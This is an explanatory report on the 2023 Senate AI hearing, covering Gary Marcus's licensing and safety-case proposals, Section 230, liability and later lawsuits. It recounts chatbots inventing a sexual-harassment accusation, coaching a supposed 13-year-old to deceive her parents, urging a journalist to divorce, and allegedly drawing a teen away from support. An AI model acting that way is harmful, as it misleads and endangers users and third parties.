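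Marcus answered that the sums at stake were enormous and that "missions drift". His example was OpenAI, whose chief executive was sitting next to him. The company's original mission statement promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Seven years later, Marcus said, OpenAI was largely beholden to Microsoft, and their competition with Google over search had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products and play down safety. He concluded that independent scientists had to examine AI systems, "not just after products are released, but before".

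OpenAI had some protection against this drift because a nonprofit governed it and, as Booker noted, it had capped its investors' returns. But the cap did not make models cheaper to train, and OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money. Marcus's argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. He told Booker that Altman's values had become clear that day, but that "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them".

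### The evidence for distrust

Marcus's evidence was mostly a set of single cases of uneven strength. The oddest, in his prepared statement, was a false conspiracy story about the Senate and aliens that GPT-4 had written. He did not mention it aloud or include it in the version of his remarks that ran in TIME (Marcus, 2023). The story shows that GPT-4 would write an elaborate falsehood about a real institution on request. Marcus's larger claim was that these systems would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", but a single story cannot show that people would believe such lies or that the systems would produce them at that scale.

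The law professor's case is stronger because nobody intended to deceive. A chatbot falsely accused him of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He had not chosen to use the chatbot, so no warning to its users could have protected him. Marcus added that such inventions make it easier to deny real evidence, but his only source was an unnamed lawyer who told him that defendants were starting to do so.

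He also described a chatbot, available to millions of children, that told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. It took only a question to find this fault, so an outside reviewer could probably have found it before release. It is less clear that a review would have helped the professor. Reviewers could have established that a model invents accusations, but not whom it would accuse, and OpenAI already knew that its models made things up. The reviewers would have had to decide how much invention was acceptable.

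Marcus's best evidence was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that led him to turn to policy, because it involved a company's decision as well as a model's mistake. He had predicted the hallucinations in an essay, but he had not expected Microsoft to keep Sydney on the market after the journalist Kevin Roose reported that it had recommended he get a divorce. Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot Tay after problems, and Meta had done the same with a language model called Galactica. Microsoft did limit the length of Sydney's conversations. An outside reviewer might have accepted that, but none existed, and Microsoft made the decision alone.

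None of these cases shows how often such failures happen. Marcus could have replied that outsiders had no way to find out, which was part of his complaint.

### How the review would work

When Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Marcus proposed a safety review before any widespread release, a "nimble monitoring agency" with power to recall products, and public money for safety research. He compared the review to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

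He explained the review more fully to Hirono. To get a license, a developer would have to "make a safety case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms". A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a product is safe enough to release. The term comes from engineering more than medicine. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain, for example, have to write one. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers can refuse a license if the evidence is thin, without having to find the danger themselves.

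In his written answers of 13 June, Marcus compared this process to academic peer review. Outside experts would evaluate the safety case and could demand more data or further safeguards. A small release for research might need only "simple registration", while larger releases would face much closer scrutiny. He did not say what a small commercial chatbot would need. This gap matters because a model can do serious harm without a huge audience, and one of his own examples was an open-source model that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide.

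Marcus wanted developers to release systems in stages. He told Blumenthal that a company would find problems sooner if it first offered a system to one million or ten million users instead of 100 million or more. In an interview with TechCrunch that week, he described holding a series of trials before a large-scale release and discussing the costs and benefits after each one.

An invented example shows what the stages could achieve. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, independently of what happens to the others. The chance that at least one case occurs is:

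1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^users

| People using the product | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (a large drug trial) | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

A release to a million people would have more than a one in three chance of producing no cases of harm. A release to ten million would almost certainly produce some, and if the developer then fixed the fault, about 90 of the 100 people would escape harm. This works only if somebody notices the cases and connects them to the product. It would do little about slow changes in people's political opinions, which Marcus also feared, or about a weapon that needs only one competent user.

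Marcus's proposed monitoring agency would keep checking products after release and could "call things back". A recall, like the withdrawal of a license, would come too late for a published model. Marcus told TechCrunch that Meta had been "a little bit careless" with LLaMA, which was already in circulation. He would probably have allowed a fair amount of open-source development, with limits on how people could deploy it.

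He also wanted to know what developers had trained their models on, because the choice of data affects a model's biases. He told Blumenthal that the general public need not know exactly what is in a system, but "some enforcement arm" should be able to examine the systems and the data and run its own tests. This arrangement would let a company keep its data secret from competitors. In his written answers, he added that all deployed generative systems should carry watermarks, hidden signals that would help investigators trace harmful output to its source.

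The research money was for AI that could reason about human values, which Marcus thought language models did badly. He said developers usually taught models to refuse harmful requests by collecting labelled examples of harm and comparing new requests with them, an approach he called "not broad enough". He also told Booker that scientists still lacked good tools for detecting misinformation or a rise in cybercrime. Marcus had argued for years that AI needed methods other than language models, so the funding would have favoured his side of a scientific dispute, though the case for detection tools did not depend on which side was right.

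### Where the drug comparison breaks down

Marcus borrowed three features of drug approval: the company has to prove its case, it tests the product on growing numbers of people, and the regulator keeps monitoring the product after approval. The FDA's long record shows that a government can hold back a profitable product until outsiders have examined the evidence. Kennedy called the review "a good one", although he was not sure he agreed with it.

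But a drug has a stated use, so the FDA can weigh the benefits of a blood pressure pill against its side effects, knowing who will take it and why. A general chatbot may help one person with homework and another with fraud, and reviewers would have to weigh all of those uses together. Hirono raised much the same difficulty about Montgomery's proposal.

A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers update their models and other people build on them. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that used OpenAI's models to carry out tasks on the internet. He said it frightened him, and that an outside agency should have asked for reassurance about cybersecurity before its release. However, OpenAI had not made Auto-GPT, and its review of GPT-4 could not have covered a product that did not exist yet. A volunteer who publishes free software is also unlikely to have the resources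 for anything like a clinical trial.

A chatbot test also puts different people at risk than a drug trial does. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and doctors monitor them. Testing a chatbot on a million people also tests it on everyone they write to or about. Those people, like the law professor, may not have agreed to take part, and no doctor monitors what happens to them.

Another objection came from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, which argued that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that this danger was greater for a product people could use for expression, such as a chatbot, than for a drug. Independent reviewers would reduce this risk only if officials could not overrule them. Marcus wanted neutral experts but did not explain how he would keep them neutral.

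### A Cabinet-level agency

Marcus told Durbin that he favored a Cabinet-level organization because there were many risks, existing agencies had too much information to keep up with, and oversight required technical expertise and coordination. He accepted that bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could respond in some ways, but he wanted one agency devoted full-time to AI.

A Cabinet-level body does not quite fit Marcus's other model, the FDA, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. By June he had dropped the term "Cabinet-level". His written answers describe a national agency that would look for new risks and opportunities, coordinate existing agencies and find gaps in the law. He said he was not an expert in how agencies are structured, but suggested starting from the FDA's organization chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds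 of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation.

The agency would need people who understood the technology and did not work for the companies. When TechCrunch asked Marcus where they would come from, he named himself and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. He estimated that 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise and said that not all of them worked for Google or Microsoft. He still called it "a real worry" to find enough auditors and give them a reason to do the work. He also told the interviewer, who had asked, that he was interested in a role himself. This gave him a personal stake in his proposal, though a much smaller one than OpenAI or IBM had in theirs.

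### CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

In his opening statement, Marcus also suggested an international body like CERN, but focused on AI safety. Altman and Coons then brought up other institutions. All of these institutions do quite different jobs, but the speakers discussed them as if they were much the same.

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva, funded by about two dozen mostly European countries. Its scientists run particle accelerators and publish what they find. An AI version would give scientists enough computing power to study large models without depending on a company. Durbin wrongly described CERN as "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose". He then asked how an international body could regulate everyone involved in AI, but CERN is not an example of how to do this because it has no authority over anyone else's research.

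Altman preferred the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It cannot punish a country itself, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council. AI models are harder to inspect because copying one leaves no physical material, like uranium, to measure. The nearest physical equivalent is the chips used for training, and Altman pointed to the chip supply chain as a source of American influence over other countries. He admitted that the idea of an international body for AI sounded naive. When Graham later raised China, Altman said a world organization was not necessary, as long as some set of controls had global effect.

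Coons suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose scientists assess published climate research. It doesn't run a laboratory or inspect anyone, and governments approve the summaries of its reports. Coons valued it for giving countries a common account of the facts even when they disagreed about what to do. This is the easiest of the three models to copy, because governments give up very little power. But an AI version would depend on what AI companies chose to publish, which was the problem Marcus had started with.

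Marcus wanted research from his CERN for AI, but he also wanted a global agency to coordinate policy. He thought companies might support such an agency because they would not want to train 190 models, one for each country's rules. That was an exaggeration, since a developer can adapt one model to many countries with filters and settings, although complying with 190 sets of rules would still be expensive. Marcus told Durbin that how to get governments to agree was "probably over my pay grade". He told Coons that global politics was not his specialty, but that the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, should be involved.

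### Agreement and disagreement with Altman

Marcus and Altman agreed that a new US agency should license some AI systems, that outsiders should test them before release, and that the rules needed international reach. Both thought regulation could burden small companies too heavily, and Marcus also warned about regulatory capture. They differed over what the agency should review and what it should ask.

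| | Altman | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest rules | What a model can do | How many people would use it |
| What needs permission | Development and release | Wide release |
| What the developer has to show | That the model passes set safety tests | That its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Models already on the market | Outside the licensing regime | Open to monitoring and recall |
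| Training data | No offer to disclose it | Open to an enforcement body |

Marcus's plan would have required a review of Sydney before Microsoft released it to the public. Altman's would not have, because he did not want to require licenses for models with the abilities of 2023. His agency would be much more concerned about a very capable model, even if only a few hundred people used it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, gives the later example of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software. A few criminals with such a model could do more damage than millions of ordinary people using a mediocre chatbot.

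Marcus and Altman also differed on how fast AI would advance. Marcus told Blumenthal that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, and most of his proposals dealt with products already in use. Altman thought much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off. Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause in training, but he told Hawley that the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases. He thought research had to continue so that the country could keep pace with foreign rivals.

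Marcus had questioned whether OpenAI submitted to the audits it recommended. He also asked for a stricter kind of judgement than Altman did. A developer can pass every test on a list, but in a safety case it must also explain why those tests were enough. Reviewers of a safety case can also rely more on their own opinions, so two panels could reach different decisions about the same model.

### What Marcus thought later

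Near the end of the hearing, Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" from the next seat. Two years later, Marcus (2025) wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He said that the hearing had felt like the highlight of his life, but that almost nothing discussed there had come about. The United States had no national AI agency, and he saw no working system of international governance.

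Marcus gave several reasons for his change of mind. Altman had told Kennedy he had no equity in OpenAI, but had not mentioned an indirect stake through Y Combinator or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman told Congress he supported regulation. Fortune reported that when Altman returned to Congress in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. Marcus inferred that Altman was "phenomenal at reading the room". Altman's omissions about his financial interests are better evidence for this than his change of position, since a person can honestly change his mind in two years. They also support Marcus's 2023 argument that oversight should not depend on whether an executive seems sincere.

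In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release, and Marcus briefly thought he had won. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, he called the order very much like the first suggestion he had given Senator Kennedy. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had already compared AI models to drugs, floating the idea of vetting new ones "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

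Marcus had proposed to Kennedy a review that a company had to pass. The order instead set up government benchmarks for dangerous cybersecurity abilities and a voluntary process for classified testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out a clause saying that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Less than two weeks later, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus welcomed the encouragement to test but called that part of the order, which companies could ignore, too weak and too narrow.

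### Who can look inside the models in 2026

Independent evaluators have better access than they did when the Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4. Anthropic has announced that it is giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that grew out of that work, "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. This is close to the access Marcus wanted for independent scientists, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo Research and a similar group called Transluce as relying on "whatever access they can negotiate". Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also test models mainly by agreement with the companies.

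The article supports a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would build up a sector of independent organizations to verify AI developers' work. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a review of the bill's 269 pages, found that several key provisions came from aviation safety. The Institute for Law & AI noted in 2026 that the sponsors had released the bill as a discussion draft for comment and had not yet introduced it.

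Of the international proposals, Coons's has come closest to happening. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to assess existing research, but the panel can't make rules or inspect companies. Bengio, whom Marcus had named as an independent expert, leads the International AI Safety Report, which also reviews published evidence. Government AI safety institutes have a network for sharing testing methods. Nobody has built a CERN for AI safety on the scale Marcus had in mind, and no worldwide body can inspect AI models as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

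The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access, though only to models on the EU market. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can use this power to check compliance or investigate serious risks, but a developer does not need its approval before releasing a model.

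## Section 230 and the right to sue AI companies

Licensing, audits and safety reviews all rely on officials or experts to judge an AI system. Hawley instead wanted to let people sue a company whose AI system harmed them. They could do that only if no law protected the company, so Durbin and Graham asked whether Section 230 protects AI developers as it does social media platforms.

### Whose words a chatbot produces

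Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the social network. Graham compared the network to a billboard company that puts up somebody else's slander.

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is its provider, so Marcus's distinction between reproducing and generating content matters legally. Nobody had written the false accusation against the law professor, for example, before a chatbot generated it. If Section 230 had covered the chatbot's maker, the professor might have had nobody to sue. Courts built the immunity "around publication, not design", according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh's blog, *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*.

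Developers can counter that others supplied the content, because a model learns from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. This is plausible if a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence or summarise a web page, but much less so if the model adds an accusation that was in neither the prompt nor the page. Section 230 might therefore protect one sentence of an answer and not the next. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, think it does not cover AI companies, and that the lawyer Jess Miers disagrees. Wyden and Cox know what they intended in 1996, but courts have to interpret the words Congress passed.

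A German court has since made much the same distinction as Marcus, although Section 230 does not apply in Germany. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, Glyn Moody reported in Techdirt in July 2026. The court treated the overview as Google's own content because the model had made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

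### Altman's answers on the shield

Durbin reminded Altman that Altman had said on a podcast earlier that year that he agreed Section 230 did not apply to generative AI. When Durbin asked what Congress should learn from the law, Altman said he did not yet know the right answer.

Graham described a mother who complained three times to a social media company that bullies were using its app to torment her child. The company never replied, the child died by suicide and the family could not sue. Altman agreed that Congress should not let this happen again, and Marcus and Montgomery both supported liability for harm. When Graham asked, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 for its tool and added, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Graham later asked whether OpenAI claimed any similar legal protection, and Altman replied, "No, I don't think we're saying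 anything like that."

These answers settled less than Graham seemed to think, because Altman described OpenAI's position in May 2023 without promising to keep to it, and courts decide what the statute covers. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise, but that companies should have clear responsibility. He added that the suits against OpenAI so far had mostly been "pretty frivolous".

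Hawley later told Altman that Section 230 did not protect him. Marcus corrected him, saying "we don't even know that 230 does or does not apply here". Hawley replied that Congress could easily fix that.

### Hawley's open courthouse

Hawley expected an AI agency to end up serving the companies it regulated. Juries are harder to capture, since jurors sit for one case and have no industry career to protect. Hawley proposed a federal private right of action, which would let individuals sue under a new statute without waiting for the government. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. His examples were people who received false medical or election information. They could present evidence in court, and companies that are sued usually have to hand over relevant internal documents, so the suits could have given outsiders some of the information Marcus wanted.

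Hawley would also have allowed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. These matter most when each person loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Two million claims of $50, for example, are worth $100 million. Hawley asked how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion, well above its 2022 revenue of about $60 billion.

Class actions suit some AI harms better than others. If a company collects data from millions of children in the same way, one trial can deal with most of the questions. Claims over bad medical advice are harder to try together, because patients ask different things, have different illnesses and may or may not follow the answer.

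Altman apologised for his ignorance and asked, "Can't people sue us?" They could, because state law already allowed suits for negligence, defective products, defamation and deceptive business practices. A federal right to sue might still have helped by applying one rule across the country or by covering harms that state law did not. But Hawley did not specify a rule for what a plaintiff would have to prove, and without such a rule a right to sue would do little for plaintiffs. Altman said that clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would "definitely" be good.

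Marcus objected that the plan would make many lawyers wealthy and take too long, because litigation can last a decade or more. Hawley asked if he thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said yes, "in some ways". Hawley argued more convincingly that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them long before any verdict. However, the threat is weak if victims cannot trace the harm to a product, or if the company is too small to pay.

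Marcus also thought existing law had gaps. His main example was "wholesale misinformation", billions of false items from one source. A court can deal with a lie about a particular person, but mass political falsehoods may damage an election without causing any one voter a loss they could prove. Hawley's statute could have created a claim for those voters, but judges would still have had to put a value on the damage, and free speech law would have protected much of the material. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he did not want to rely on them alone.

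### IBM's reasonable-care standard

Montgomery told Graham that IBM wanted to make liability depend on reasonable care. IBM had originally proposed this as a change to Section 230 that would let a platform keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps to prevent harm. If AI companies have no such immunity, the standard is close to ordinary negligence law, under which a company is liable for harm it causes by being less careful than a sensible company would have been in the same position.

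Blumenthal suggested that this duty of care fitted with Hawley's private right of action. "Yes, that's exactly right," Montgomery said. In written answers less than three weeks later, she asked for AI rules to be enforced by agencies "rather than through a private right of action".

The reversal was limited. She also wrote that AI needed no new liability framework, because judges could work through most questions using the common law, the rules they develop case by case. Someone harmed by a chatbot could therefore still sue for negligence, but not for breach of a new AI statute. The right to sue for negligence would also depend on how Congress worded the law IBM wanted, which would override state laws on similar concerns, since negligence is mostly state law. She was clear that AI should not get Section 230's protection. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee also favors the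 common law, arguing that courts could have developed rules for online platforms if Section 230 had not stopped the law from developing so early.

### OpenAI's plan for sharing the blame

Durbin asked Altman in writing what the "new framework" he had mentioned at the hearing should contain. Altman replied on 22 June that AI services, the businesses building on them and users should share responsibility "for the choices that they each control". Under this framework, a court would look at what each had deliberately done, asking whether the developer had clearly stated which uses it allowed "or developed reasonable safeguards", and whether the user had broken the rules or got around the safeguards.

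Read literally, the word "or" might let a developer defend itself by pointing to its terms of use even if its safeguards were poor. Altman probably meant the two as examples, since he also wanted companies to meet a baseline of safety and disclose risks.

He warned that developers might make models refuse useful requests if they feared every lawsuit, but could profit while the public bore the harm if they faced none. He also worried that companies might disclose fewer risks if plaintiffs could use the disclosures against them. That concern is reasonable, though a law could address it by requiring disclosure.

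Altman's three groups leave out people who never used the product, such as the law professor or the victim of a crime that a chatbot helped someone plan. These people made no choice that a court could weigh, so the companies and the user would have to divide the whole loss. In his answer, Altman did not explain how they would divide it, or what would happen if one of them could not pay.

### Who would pay for bad medical advice

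Suppose a start-up sells an app that answers questions about medicines, using OpenAI's model. A patient asks how to stop taking an anti-seizure drug, and the app suggests a schedule that reduces the dose too quickly. The patient follows it, has a seizure and loses $200,000 in medical costs and wages. OpenAI's terms required the start-up to have a professional check such advice, but the start-up did not.

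Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a real case close to this one. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. The suit concerns OpenAI's own product, so there was no start-up to share the blame.

Under Altman's approach, a jury might assign 70 per cent of the blame to the start-up for ignoring the terms, 20 per cent to OpenAI for weak safeguards and 10 per cent to the patient for not calling a doctor. These percentages are illustrative, as Altman gave none.

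Start-up: 70% × $200,000 = $140,000

OpenAI: 20% × $200,000 = $40,000

Patient: 10% × $200,000 = $20,000

If OpenAI owes a patient $40,000 in damages and a bankrupt start-up owes the other $140,000, the patient collects only $40,000 when each company is liable for just its own share. In a letter to Senate leaders, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended joint and several liability, which would let the patient collect the full $180,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI could then try to recover $140,000 from the start-up. LawAI also wanted to limit contracts that let powerful developers pass the cost to someone else. Without such limits, OpenAI's terms could require the start-up to repay OpenAI's $40,000 as well.

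IBM's standard starts with whether each company was careful enough. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the app gets 100,000 questions a year about stopping a medicine, and one answer in 50,000 causes a $200,000 injury.

Expected harm = 100,000 × 1/50,000 × $200,000 = $400,000 a year

If sending these questions to a pharmacist would prevent nearly all the injuries for $150,000 a year, the start-up was careless not to do it. If the pharmacist would cost $1 million and nothing cheaper would work, the start-up was not careless under this test, and the patient bears the loss. The same test applies separately to OpenAI. Courts rarely apply the calculation so literally, and they may also ask whether a company should have offered the product at all.

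Hawley's right of action would let the patient sue both companies in federal court, but the outcome would depend on the statute's standard of liability. The statute could require proof of carelessness, as IBM's standard does, or make companies pay for any harm their product caused. The table assumes that the patient remains 10 per cent responsible unless the statute makes companies liable without proof of carelessness.

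| Rule | Start-up pays | OpenAI pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 protects both companies | Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 |
| Altman's shared responsibility | $140,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Reasonable care, only the start-up careless | $180,000 | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Reasonable care, both companies careful | Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 |
| Hawley's right, carelessness required | As under reasonable care | As under reasonable care | As under reasonable care |
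| Hawley's right, harm alone enough | $200,000 between the two companies | $200,000 between the two companies | Nothing |

The start-up may also have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than OpenAI. It can argue that another company's model produced the words, whereas OpenAI has to attribute them to the user or the training data. The patient would reply that the start-up helped to create the answer by designing the app and writing its instructions to the model.

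### The bill to remove the shield

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023, four weeks after the hearing. Axios (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether AI-made works would qualify for Section 230 immunity. Blumenthal called the bill a first step towards writing the rules of AI (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023).

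The U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023) would remove immunity for claims involving an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI, so both OpenAI and the start-up in the medical example would lose it. The bill keeps one protection, for services that remove or restrict objectionable material in good faith, which a company could still use to defend a chatbot's refusal to answer.

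Hawley's office said the bill would empower people to sue in federal or state court, but the bill would only remove a defence. It did not create the new right of action that Hawley had described in May, so a plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law. Insurance Journal's *Bipartisan Bill Would End Section 230 Immunity for Generative AI* (2023) reported that the bill would let people sue social media companies for spreading deepfakes. The bill's text is narrower and apparently would not cover a network that merely hosted a deepfake its user had made elsewhere.

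Above the Law objected that the bill's definition of generative AI would cover many other services. For example, a social network that offered an AI writing aid could lose its immunity when a user wrote a defamatory post with it. The column also asked why Congress needed the bill if Section 230 already did not cover AI. This second objection is weak because a short clarifying law could save years of litigation.

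On 13 December 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Hawley's office. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

Later federal proposals differed on whether to limit or expand the right to sue AI companies. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish information about the models. That September, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. This is much closer to Hawley's idea at the hearing. Brad Carson, president of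 the advocacy group ARI, warned senators against giving AI broad immunity, saying that such protections for new industries "rarely age well".

### The lawsuits arrive

In June 2023, with no federal right to sue in place, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The case supports Altman's view that people could already sue, but it shows how hard it is to prove that a developer should have done more.

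The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, to go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech. The companies Garcia sued agreed to settle in January 2026.

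The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a similar case in August 2025. They accused the company of putting engagement before safety and said ChatGPT had drawn their son away from people who could support him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

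*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reported, citing NBC News, that OpenAI also argued that Section 230 blocked the family's claims. Lawyers commonly raise every available defence, partly because a company can lose the right to use one it leaves out. Even so, Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection, and the company was now claiming it in a case much like the one Graham had described.

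The rest of OpenAI's defence followed Altman's written answer to Durbin. The company blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and pointed to its terms, which required parental consent for teenagers and banned use for self-harm. But Altman had told Ossoff at the 2023 hearing that people got around the age rules "all the time", so OpenAI could hardly call breaches of those rules unforeseeable. Marcus had also mentioned a suicide linked to a chatbot at that hearing. Neither remark proves that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

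Other suits test what developers owe to people who never used their products. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The following month, a widow suing over the attack argued that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

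Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private suits in the same week, including a proposed class action over children's data. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. OpenAI made those claims itself, so Section 230 should be little help against that accusation, whoever counts as the author of ChatGPT's answers. Nine state courts are due to consider many of the same issues and could reach different results, which a single federal standard might have avoided.

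Section 230 has meanwhile become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a case against Meta that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument in a lower federal court in those states therefore cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms would have to fight long and expensive suits. The ruling makes it more likely that people suing AI companies will see internal evidence, but it does not govern appeals in the state courts where many of the OpenAI cases are.

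The same court had also considered who is responsible when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer. It held that under federal hacking law, the person gains access, not the agent. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's negligence coverage that the hard part was working out which person that was.

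## The harms senators asked about and the answers they got

A right to sue would help people only after AI had hurt them. Senators also asked what harm to expect and what the companies would do to prevent it. Besides children's safety, they asked mainly about elections, jobs, copyright and privacy, and Altman gave most of the answers.

### Elections

Hawley began with a paper posted online seven weeks earlier, Chu, Andreas and colleagues' *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023). He said it showed that a model given a particular set of news stories could predict people's opinions "with remarkable accuracy". He asked what would happen when companies, campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to get the response they wanted from voters.

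The researchers took BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on online news, television or radio. They then compared its predictions with people's answers to national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. They did not test whether it could predict how anyone would vote. The correlation between predictions and answers was 0.458 for COVID-19 and 0.104 overall for consumer confidence, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The predictions therefore accounted for about 21% of the variation in the COVID-19 answers and about 1% of the variation in the consumer confidence answers.

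COVID-19: 0.458² ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Consumer confidence: 0.104² ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A campaign would learn more from an ordinary poll than from the first result. Being able to predict an opinion also doesn't mean being able to change it. Two years later, researchers were still trying to make the predictions accurate. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues wrote in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that describing a group to a model and asking for the group's views had not reliably reproduced the real spread of answers. They proposed training models directly on survey data instead.

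Altman did not question the paper, but he was more worried about persuasion, including what he called "interactive disinformation" delivered one-on-one. He thought some regulation would be wise, and wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI. He also expected the public to adapt, as it had when Photoshop made people suspicious of pictures, though he said this time it would be "on steroids".

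The Photoshop comparison works for fake images but less well for conversation, because a chatbot can steer someone with carefully selected true facts, leaving nothing fake to spot. Marcus told Hawley that the manipulation might be subtle and even unintentional, depending on whether a model had learned from The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times or Reddit. Later research supports his concern about training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that governments' control of the media also affects the models.

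Klobuchar raised a more practical worry, that ChatGPT could send voters to the wrong place. She chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, and had just introduced a bill on political advertisements. After ChatGPT directed her imaginary voters to 1234 Elm Street, she asked what OpenAI planned to do about such errors. Altman described the company's existing refusals, policies and monitoring, and promised nothing new. Monitoring for false tweets produced in bulk would not help a single voter who asks where to vote and gets an invented address. To help that voter, the answer would have to state that the location is unknown or refer them to an election office.

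Montgomery told Coons that the data and performance of any algorithm used in elections should have to be disclosed. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law to require this, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework.

### Jobs

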